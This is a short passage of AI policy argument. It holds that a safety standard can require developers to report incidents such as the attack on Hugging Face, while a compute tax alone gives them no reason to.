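Trial and error can still work for smaller harms, and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face can give some warning of larger ones. But regulators can learn from incidents only if they hear about them. A safety standard can require developers to report incidents, whereas a compute tax on its own gives them no reason to.
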